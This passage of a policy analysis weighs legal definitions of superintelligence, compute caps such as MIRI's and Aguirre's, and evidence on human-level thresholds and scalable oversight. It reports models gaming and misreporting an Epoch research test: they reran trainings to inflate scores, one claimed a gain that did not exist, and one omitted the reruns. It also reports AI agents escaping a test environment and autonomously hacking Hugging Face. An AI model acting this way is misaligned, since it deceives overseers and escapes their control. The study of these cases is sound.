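The problem is worse in a treaty, which is ControlAI's larger aim. A system that could overwhelm the police of a small island state might be no match for China's. If the line depended on the weakest signatory, it would be very low. If each country used its own defenses, the same model would be a superintelligence in some places and an ordinary product in others. The second Sanders-Casar definition avoids some of this by referring to humanity as a whole, but it covers only the most extreme systems.

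### Whether the precursor rules would catch ordinary models

The draft's definition may not cover any existing machine, but its precursor rules would apply to the industry immediately. They require developers to filter training data and to avoid rewarding a model for the listed skills. Developers must also identify and manage general abilities that are "reasonably liable" to produce gains in those skills through shared techniques or knowledge. Programming is one such ability, because a model that can repair software can usually find ways to break it. Fluent, persuasive writing helps with manipulation, and knowledge of chemistry helps with weapons work.

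If the company whose agent programs as well as a professional engineer trains a better programmer, an evaluator will probably find that it is a better hacker too. The intent offence may not apply, because the company did not aim for that, but the court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence, and the company would have to rely on its precautions looking reasonable. The financial skill sets an even lower threshold. A trading program that earned enough to rent its own server could arguably obtain assets "sufficient to acquire" infrastructure, whatever its other limitations.

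The draft limits the regulations. The burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk, and the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament why they go no further than the threats require and review that explanation every six months. Sensible regulations might leave most products alone. But these limits do not apply to the offences that carry life sentences, which depend on material improvement and have no minimum level of skill. Reason's objection to the list of traits in the Sanders-Casar bill also applies here, except that keeping an existing model might be lawful where improving it would not.

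A narrower power in the draft comes closer to matching the draft's purpose. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months if a listed skill "has reached, or is approaching" a level that threatens national security, even if the developer had broken no rule. Each renewal would need a fresh review and a statement to Parliament. Because the power depends on a level of danger, the Home Secretary could use it without proving that anyone has built a superintelligence. It also places a great deal of trust in the Home Secretary.

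### The government's response

Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for legislation. The government refused to support it the same day, saying a ban was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days after the bill was introduced, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Parliament set the second reading for November 13, but Pinsent Masons notes that bills introduced this way very rarely become law without government support.

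Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it, through existing bodies such as the financial and data protection regulators. Baroness Lloyd set out that policy in January in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). It suits a biased hiring tool much better than a system that could resist regulators. But Lloyd also told the Lords that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, prioritises tracking abilities that would help AI evade human control. The government is already trying to measure something close to the power in ControlAI's definition, but the results have no legal consequences.

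That work depends on access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI when MPs questioned him after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Sobel's bill might not have changed that outcome. ControlAI's draft gives inspectors a right to test, but its offences do not cover activity wholly abroad, and Anthropic is an American company. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

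## Replacing the capability line with a measurable stand-in, or doing without one

All four positions so far require someone to find out what a system can do, which is usually possible only once the system exists. Some campaigners think this is too late and would instead limit the computing power used in training. Other critics doubt that comparing machines with people measures anything that should matter in law.

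### The MIRI agreement

The most detailed proposal to limit computing power is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, first published in November 2025 according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) in each training run and apply a rule that depends on the total.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
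| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer reports it in advance and uses only approved techniques; US and Chinese inspectors on site must consent in writing, and the coalition can pause it |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 | Banned |

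Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower limit in a week and the upper limit in two years. Owners of larger clusters would have to move them to a declared, monitored site. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as that limit allows. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the upper limit by mid-2025.

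This rule does not compare AI with people. If a company wanted to train the agent that programs like a professional engineer and is average at everything else, a regulator would not have to decide whether programming is a broad range of tasks. The company could train it with 9 × 10^23 operations if inspectors agreed, but not with 2 × 10^24. The rule would treat an inefficient run that produced a mediocre chatbot more harshly than an efficient run that produced a model highly skilled at hacking, although inspectors could pause the second run if they noticed that skill.

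Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. "Scaling laws" are formulas for how a model's prediction errors shrink as training grows, but MIRI points out that they assume fixed algorithms and data, and that nobody has a reliable way to convert a smaller error into an ability such as doing AI research. MIRI therefore sets the limit well below the largest existing models, because it believes there is a dangerous level but doesn't know where it is. It admits that even a limit of 10^24 operations is a gamble.

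*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) explains that testing after training would leave governments with a much harder job. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Training also produces many copies of the model, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. Inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

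### Aguirre's higher caps

Aguirre backs up his risk tiers with caps of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The second cap is roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, and no model had reached it when he wrote in March 2025.

His counting method is stricter than his numerical limit because the total includes every computation that feeds into a system's output. A developer who used a huge model to generate training data for a small one would have to count the computation for both. The speed cap limits how fast an existing model may run, which the MIRI agreement leaves largely unregulated.

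The thousandfold gap reflects different aims. Aguirre wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a cap is unlikely to stop an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low, and he relies on licensing and liability for that. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before any system can automate AI research, so they rely mainly on the cap. A model's abilities matter mainly in the monitored runs below the cap, which the coalition can pause if the model shows worrying skills.

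### How quickly a cap wears out

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less computation every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at a fixed cap would after five years match one that used 243 times as much computation at the start (3⁵). A run at MIRI's limit would then match one of 2.4 × 10^26 operations under the original methods, about sixty times what DeepSeek-R1 used.

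Governments could lower the cap to compensate, but enforcement would get harder each time. Keeping the permitted ability constant for five years would mean cutting the limit to about 4 × 10^21 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in three days. The largest cluster allowed to run unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, to about a fifteenth of one H100. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

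The threefold rate is uncertain, and differences between estimates compound quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025.

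| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Gain after five years | Time until MIRI's cap allows what Aguirre's would have allowed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 32× | 10 years |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 243× | 6.3 years |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 7,776× | 3.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 100,000× | 3 years |
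| 60× | MIRI, high end | About 780 million× | 1.7 years |

The lower rows are poor forecasts of what would happen under a cap. Epoch AI notes that tenfold progress a year implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better training data probably accounts for much of it. MIRI measured how fast cheaper models catch up with a level others have already reached. Developers can speed that up by training small models on the output of large ones, but under a cap there would be no new large models to use.

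Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason to expect a cap to erode more slowly. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time, added estimates from other studies, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. That is at most about 1.5 times a year, or eightfold over five years. Most of the rest seems to come from a few changes that help more as runs get bigger, above all the switch to the transformer design behind today's language models. A cap that stopped runs from growing would therefore also limit some of the efficiency gains.

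That is encouraging for MIRI's plan, but the experiments used at most around 10^18 operations, a millionth of the plan's limit. Epoch AI extrapolates the results to 10^23 operations and gets a gain of 2.23 times a year, or about 55-fold in five years. The experiments also leave out most of the gains from better data and from post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. Epoch AI calls the evidence on all sides shoddy, and a treaty negotiator should probably plan for gains of threefold a year or more.

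A developer can also make a model more capable without a large training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in its original training, and letting a model reason for longer can change its risks with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes any duty on running a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". MIRI's separate limit on further training and Aguirre's speed cap each close part of this gap. *Beyond Training* would keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that need a closer look, which is roughly how California uses its threshold of 10^26.

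### MIRI's answer is to restrict research

Scher and colleagues reply that a cap can stay effective if the research that erodes it stops. Their treaty would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run across unmonitored sites, and on faster AI chips. Developers of the medium-sized runs the treaty permits could use only techniques on an approved list, so an inspector who found a new one would have evidence of illegal research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The head of the treaty's technical body could also lower the caps immediately on security grounds, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

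They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it here on three grounds. First, gradual progress would make the treaty unenforceable. Second, a single invention could do so without warning. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Third, researchers might succeed with an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, that needs far less computation, and the cap would not stop them. They also think enforcement is feasible because so few people do this work, perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. Governments could interview them, track their job changes and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, no matter who produced it.

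This solves the arithmetic problem, but it brings back a judgment that the cap was supposed to avoid. Officials would have to decide whether an idea would "materially advance" the world toward superintelligence, which is at least as hard as deciding whether a finished system is superintelligent. They can count operations, but no one has a comparable unit for the importance of a new training method.

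Research controls also depend on people doing the research. Barnett warns that they would be far less effective once AI systems can do it, and that governments wanting to hold back AI for more than a few months would need some such controls. The treaty allows existing models to keep running, partly because in August 2025 they did not obviously seem able to advance AI research by much. That reason is weaker now. If METR is right that AI caused most of a recent doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress, a treaty signed today might also have to require monitoring of how people use existing models, the intrusive and costly policing its drafters hoped to avoid.

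### Doubts about measuring AI against people

Some researchers object to measuring AI against human performance. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that people are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they cannot see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen plays chess better than any other human, yet a programmer can easily write software that beats him. "Human-level chess" therefore describes the limits of human brains and shows little about how hard chess is. The team accepts human performance as a reference point early in development, but thinks a field that relies on it will test machines on the wrong things.

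One proposal is to judge an AI by how quickly it learns new skills. A system with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that they cannot. Proponents argue that a checklist of skills would never be complete, whereas anyone can time how long a system takes to master something new. They also expect specialized systems to beat general ones, because a developer who divides limited resources among many tasks has less for each.

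The paper's main argument is about research goals and proposes no regulation. A legislator who borrowed the idea would presumably restrict systems that learn dangerous skills too quickly. That rule would catch a model that knows little about hacking today but could become expert overnight, which a test of present skill might miss. But it would exempt a slow learner that was already an expert hacker. The definition also still compares systems with people, since it requires a system to learn to "exceed humans". Lawmakers have a reason to use human ability as a benchmark even if it is an odd assortment of skills rather than something general, because people have to keep control of these systems.

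Another objection is that definitions of general intelligence contain value judgments. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue that such definitions present social and political choices as technical ones. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for instance, counts "economically valuable work". A ban based on it would give weight to a system's skill at accounting but might ignore its skill at comforting a dying relative, because people usually do that unpaid. Goldfeder and colleagues face the same difficulty, since they limit their definition to tasks with "utility" and leave others to decide whether that means economic value, social agreement or something else.

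Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors want more people to help decide which kinds of machine intelligence to build, but they do not propose a threshold. Their criticism applies most strongly to rules that let a company or a testing laboratory choose the tasks. It applies less to a legislature that chooses them openly, because making value judgments is part of a legislature's job.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the capability line more completely. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades as people slowly learned to use them. They think the debate about superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful mainly through their tools, and that AI will be one of those tools. ControlAI also starts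 from power rather than intelligence, but concludes that governments should ban the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting who may build advanced AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few hands, creating single points of failure.

They would focus regulation on how people use AI and on society's ability to withstand mistakes. For example, they favor better email filters over trying to build a model that refuses to write phishing emails, because the model usually cannot tell a fraudulent message from an honest one. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and research that reduces uncertainty about the risks.

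### Whether a law can do without a line

Supporters of a ban reply that any law needs a trigger. A company has to know in advance whether an act would be a crime, and a court has to be able to tell afterward. Scher and colleagues note that treaties often use numerical caps because countries interpret words differently. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the two sides could agree on that limit without believing a 149-kiloton test was harmless.

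The reply works against anyone who wants a prohibition without a definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a prohibition. Their rules have other triggers, such as a reportable incident or a harmful use. Most safety law works similarly and rarely requires anyone to decide how intelligent a product is. The disagreement is about whether such triggers would operate in time. Regulators can learn from small accidents if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, but they might never get the chance if one system could do irreversible harm soon after its training.

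The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face offers evidence for both sides. It happened during a company's internal safety exercise, so rules about how customers use AI would not have prevented it. But the damage was limited, people discovered the break-in, and OpenAI delayed some of its training as a result, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to cope. Their approach depends on whether a more capable system would leave the same room for correction.

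## Whether human level marks a boundary of danger

Most of the definitions so far measure AI against people. That makes sense in a law if a new kind of danger appears when a system reaches human ability. If danger only grows steadily with ability, a legislature could defend a limit well below or well above human level.

People who think human level marks a boundary of danger usually have one of three events in mind. AI could take over the research that improves AI, people could lose the ability to judge AI's work, or AI could start to win contests with human institutions. These events depend on different skills, so one could happen years before another.

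### AI that can replace AI researchers

Companies improve AI by paying people to think of better methods, test them and write the code. Suppose a company trains a model that does all this as well as its staff. The company can run thousands of copies day and night, and the improvements they find make the next model a better researcher, which finds further improvements sooner. Aguirre describes several such feedback loops, most of them already under way. The loop takes years when it depends on better chips and data centers, one or two years when it depends on a new model, months when AI writes training data for AI, and days or weeks when AI builds tools for itself. In March 2025 he listed only one loop as not yet possible, in which a system redesigns itself unaided.

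Arithmetic suggests that replacing researchers completely would matter more than helping them, because any work left to people limits how fast a project can go. If AI does half of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes half as long. If AI does 90%, it takes a tenth as long, and at 99% a hundredth. This implies something like a boundary, although the speedup follows a curve that steepens sharply near full automation rather than a step.

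That boundary is the ability to do an AI researcher's whole job. A system could reach it while being incompetent at law or nursing, so the argument supports a separate threshold for AI research, like those in the developers' frameworks, more strongly than a threshold at general human parity.

Human labor is also only one of the limits on AI research. Experiments need computing power, and discoveries tend to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between self-improvement and these limits. If self-improvement wins, growth could be hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Friction typically slows such growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when that would happen with automated AI research, which has only just begun.

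The best direct test so far is by Epoch AI, a research group. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a better way to train a model after its main training run. The models had no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen.

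Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method greatly slowed training, and the figure was 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although the model reported one.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the paper in their training data but fell short of its result. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but gave up after several failed experiments. The models evidently had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one.

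This is one task, and Owen and Bye stress that models a year earlier would have done far worse. AI also does much better when its goal is to raise a number by trial and error. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to a small model's training program in two days, kept about 20, and cut training time by about 11%. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* in The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people were making only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, although full self-improvement had not arrived.

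If people also did less than a tenth of the work, and AI did its share instantly, progress should have sped up more than tenfold. METR estimated a speedup of about twofold for Anthropic's models. Either people still do much more of the work than their share of decisions suggests, or computing power and slow experiments now limit progress. The second possibility would be reassuring, because replacing the remaining people would then speed up progress less than the arithmetic implies.

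### Work that people can no longer judge

The Epoch test also gave reason to distrust the models' reports of their own results. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Epoch's researchers caught this because they understood the work and checked it.

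The supervision argument holds that people begin to lose control of AI when it overtakes their best reviewers. Developers train a model partly by rewarding answers that judges rate highly, and they rely on reviewers to catch bad ones. A judge who could have done the work can usually tell a good answer from one that merely sounds good. Once the system is better than the judge, the judge can see only whether an answer looks right, so training rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. A mistake or deception that only a better expert would notice then survives, and training may even strengthen it.

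Checking work is often easier than doing it. Anyone who knows the rules can see who won a game of chess, and a computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. Advice about a merger or a war is harder to check, because years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good. So people can supervise a mathematical system far beyond their own level, but might fail to supervise a strategic adviser no better than they are.

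Researchers call this problem scalable oversight and study it with existing models, because nobody has a superintelligent one to test. In one Anthropic experiment, a model with half a billion parameters teaches one with four billion. In 2025 Engels and colleagues measured how the success of supervision changes with the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model being supervised, using four games that included debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. They expressed the gap in Elo points, from the rating system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten of every eleven points.

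*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in all four games supervision succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger, and that debate held up best. The study also covered chains, in which a weak supervisor oversees a slightly stronger one, and so on upward. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) notes that chains worked under some conditions, but that success fell below 52% when the top system was 400 points stronger than the bottom supervisor. Aguirre expects chains to fail more completely. He compares them to a fern that persuades a first grader to look after it. The first grader writes instructions for a second grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors, who has no particular reason to care about the fern.

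In these results, supervision gets worse as the capability gap grows but does not collapse at parity. The same judge can also supervise a stronger system with one method than with another. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges, both human and AI, were more accurate when two advisers debated than when they questioned a single adviser who had been assigned the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many of the errors happened because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. These findings are only weakly reassuring, because the experimenters always knew the right answers, and in real use there may be nobody who does.

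*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using the better protocols in production, and no published work on how people could review the large volume of code and experiments that automated research produces. A system does not need superhuman skill to produce more work than people can review. An engineer who would spot every error in a hundred pages of code will miss many in a hundred thousand pages, even if a mediocre system wrote the code.

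### Contests with human institutions

People who break the rules usually lose because the institutions they face have more staff, money and information. A talented fraudster has to fool auditors, banks, colleagues and eventually the police. An AI system that was better than all of them at planning, persuasion and hacking might get past them one after another, and the institutions that keep people in check would no longer restrain it.

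Aguirre also describes a version of the danger in which AI attacks nobody. A company whose rivals use AI to make better decisions has to use it too, or lose business. The system's advice keeps proving good, so the chief executive follows it without fully understanding it, and eventually only clicks "yes, go ahead". By then, abandoning the system would ruin the company. He asks readers to imagine running a firm where everybody else works a hundred times faster than they do. At that speed, the staff would finish an ordinary working week every 24 minutes.

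An institution is much stronger than any of its members, though. A single system that slightly outperformed the best person at everything would still be one mind against thousands, so the contest argument seems to put the line above human level. Copying lowers the line, because ten thousand copies of a merely competent agent, working together at high speed, are already something like an organization. The level at which AI begins to win may therefore depend more on how many copies are running than on how clever each one is.

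### How long machines took to cross the human range

If human level were a natural boundary, progress might slow down or speed up there. The research group AI Impacts collected historical evidence on this. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing from 1957, when a program played about as well as a human beginner, to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human rating. The group also published companion pages on Go, English draughts, the video game StarCraft and ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph.

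| Task | Start of the human range | End of the human range | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Beat the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | High professional level, about 2019 | About 21 |
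| ImageNet | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess ratings show no sign that progress slowed or sped up sharply when programs reached the top of the human range. The best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and by about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when it reached 3558, against a human record of 2882. These are averages between a few dates, and AI Impacts warns that the early ratings are poorly sourced.

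Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, used the chess record to argue against the idea that AI would pass from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's almost at once. That idea depends on the human range being a narrow band on a much longer scale, which is Yudkowsky's view. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compares the two positions and shows that the apparent width of the range depends heavily on the skill level from which one starts measuring. For example, Go programs took decades to climb from beginner level, then went from never having won a professional game to beating a world champion within six months.

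Recent evidence shows general models crossing the human range faster, also without a clear break. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* used technical and scientific tests to put people and models on one scale. Models passed average people in late 2022, educated people working outside their own field in early 2024, and specialists in 2025. The lab forecasts that models will pass the top human performers in October 2027. Average people score 0.55 on its scale, specialists 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so top performers are as far above specialists as specialists are above average people. On this evidence, a law that began at "top human" level would start much later than one that began at "expert" level. But each group's score rests on only two to four measurements, and the tests leave out the ambiguity and long projects of real jobs.

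The lab's later work suggests that models cross the range at different times for different skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that models have passed every human group on scientific questions, which mostly reward broad recall. They reached the level of a skilled generalist on long practical tasks around September 2026, but were still behind specialists on abstract puzzles. Four of the ten statistical runs placed the human groups differently, so the dates are rough.

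AI progress has sped up, but apparently for reasons other than reaching human level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to date from 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* reports that across thousands of real work tasks, AI's abilities are improving quickly but smoothly, and sudden surges are the exception.

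Danger can rise sharply even when ability improves smoothly. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent almost always loses, and one rated 400 points above almost always wins, so a steady climb from one to the other reverses the usual outcome. At the historical pace of chess programs, going from evenly matched to winning ten of every eleven points would have taken about nine years, and human institutions could adjust in that time. If AI made the same gain in hacking or persuasion within a few months, the losing side would experience it as a boundary, even though ability had improved smoothly.

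### Speed, copies and the state of defences

Two systems of equal ability can also pose very different dangers. A human specialist takes decades to train and works perhaps fifty hours a week. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI system can be copied exactly, including everything it has learned, and can run faster on better hardware. They expect the cost of running a given system to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job needing $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years. Many criminals could then afford large-scale use of a skill that only governments can afford to use that way now, even if no model had become more capable.

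The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, shows how much harm AI systems can do when they are far from superhuman at everything. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's most advanced models carried out the attack without human direction. The more than a thousand agents involved were therefore presumably copies of those two. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a separate case on July 20, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted material on the code-sharing site GitHub.

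At that time, AI was much worse than people at many ordinary jobs. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports a best score of 16.1% that July, by Claude Fable 5. The models in the incident were unreleased and may have been better, but even at twice that score they would have failed about two-thirds of the projects. In November, Anthropic reported a new best score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Yet Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's own work tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

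The target's defences mattered as well. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team first tried to use an AI laboratory's model against the attack, but the model's safeguards against hacking got in the way. The team switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers had slowed the defenders, and the same agents might have failed against a better-prepared target.

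Supporters of a high threshold can reply that people stopped this break-in, whereas harm above their threshold would be irreversible. But the break-in also fits the view that harm simply grows with skill, speed and numbers, and an incident that people survived can't show which view is right.

Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not use comparison with people. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to slow or shut down a model. Possible triggers include an AI's attempt to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order, and conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Companies would have to build in advance a way to shut their models down. The bill would cover a mediocre system that did enormous damage, which a human-level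 definition would miss, but it works only if a shutdown can end the damage.

### Manageable, but with nowhere to stop

Aguirre accepts much of the case against a boundary. He writes that expert-level general AI, even if autonomous, "could be manageable", because the world already contains many very capable people and more or less keeps them in order, though he expects such systems to be extremely disruptive. He draws a line near human level because AI would not stay there, since "there's no human-level barrier to cognition". Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence.

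He thinks AI would move past human level because developers compete for profit and power, users need systems at least as strong as their rivals', and the AI can improve itself. He also thinks people could still prevent this runaway if a few developers who were not racing each other controlled the technology. Human level matters in this argument because it is roughly the last point at which people could still decide to stop, even if nothing dramatic happens when a system reaches it.

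The comparison with capable people is the weakest part of the argument. Societies can manage talented people partly because there are few of them, they need sleep, and the police can arrest them. A million copies of one expert working at many times human speed would have none of those limits. Aguirre's concession is therefore reasonable for a modest number of systems but doubtful for a large number, and a law based on it would need to limit speed and numbers as well as ability. His proposed cap on the computing power used to run a system would partly do this.

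A ban on AI that automates AI research, like the one Casar has in mind, could leave far more products legal than a line at human level. It could replace that line if self-improvement were the only pressure, but the other two pressures would remain, and human researchers would keep improving the models, though more slowly.

### Evidence that would distinguish a boundary from a slope

Each of the three arguments predicts something that researchers could look for.

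| Argument | Findings that would show a boundary | Findings that would show a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | AI progress hardly speeds up while AI does part of the research, then leaps when AI can do all of it | Progress speeds up in proportion to the share of research that AI does |
| Supervision | Reviewers stay accurate until a system matches them, then their accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls steadily as the gap widens, and better procedures postpone the fall |
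| Contests | Systems below human level fail against alert defenders however many copies run, and systems above it nearly always win | Extra copies, higher speed or poor defences make up for lower ability |

The supervision experiments so far fit a gradual rise in danger, although they use games and small models. The July incident suggests that numbers and weak defences can substitute for ability, but it is only partial evidence about contests because Hugging Face's defenders do not seem to have been on the alert. Every measurement of self-improvement comes from systems that cannot yet do the whole job, and by simple arithmetic most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work. A steady trend up to that point would therefore not rule out a jump beyond it.

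Epoch plans to expand its test and run it again. Rising scores would show how close AI is to doing the whole job, but not how much this speeds up progress. To measure the speedup, outsiders would need figures that only the companies have, such as how many hours of a project still need a person and how long the project took. A government could require companies to report those figures now, before anyone has settled whether the threshold belongs at human level.

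## Which humans, and under what conditions

Each of the three arguments compares AI with a different group of people: a company's research staff, the reviewers who check AI's work, or the institutions that restrain it. A law that refers only to "human level" does not specify which group it means. Even if it names one, that group's score depends on which members take the test, how long they have and which tools they may use.

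GPQA Diamond is a set of hard graduate-level science questions, for which General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists three human scores. People with or pursuing PhDs in the relevant field got 81.2% in the original study, but a second group of PhD-level experts, recruited by OpenAI, got 69.7%. Skilled people with PhD-level training in other subjects, who had incentives to do well, got 21.9%. A model that scored 75% would do worse than the first group of experts, better than the second, and more than three times as well as the non-specialists.

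### How testers build a human baseline

A human baseline is the score that people get on the tasks an AI will face. Testers recruit the people, set rules on time, tools and pay, mark the answers, and pick one figure to stand for the group, such as the average or best score.

Some teams take great care in choosing human participants and test conditions. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment about which experiments to run, researchers recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Oxford, and paid each to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task with the same time and computing power as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline. For the mathematics test *Soohak* (2026), participants got $340 (about $75 an hour) and 4.5 hours, with internet search and algebra software but no AI. Anyone who tried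 all 79 problems had less than three and a half minutes for each. The researchers also admit that conditions varied between sessions.

Other baselines are much weaker. In the lab's collection, the human scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, come from one three-time Olympiad gold medalist, who scored 90%, and one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, when guessing would earn 25%. They may have known little or had little reason to try. The expert score, 89.8%, is an estimate by the exam's creators. The lab cites Wei and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support comparisons between humans and AI.

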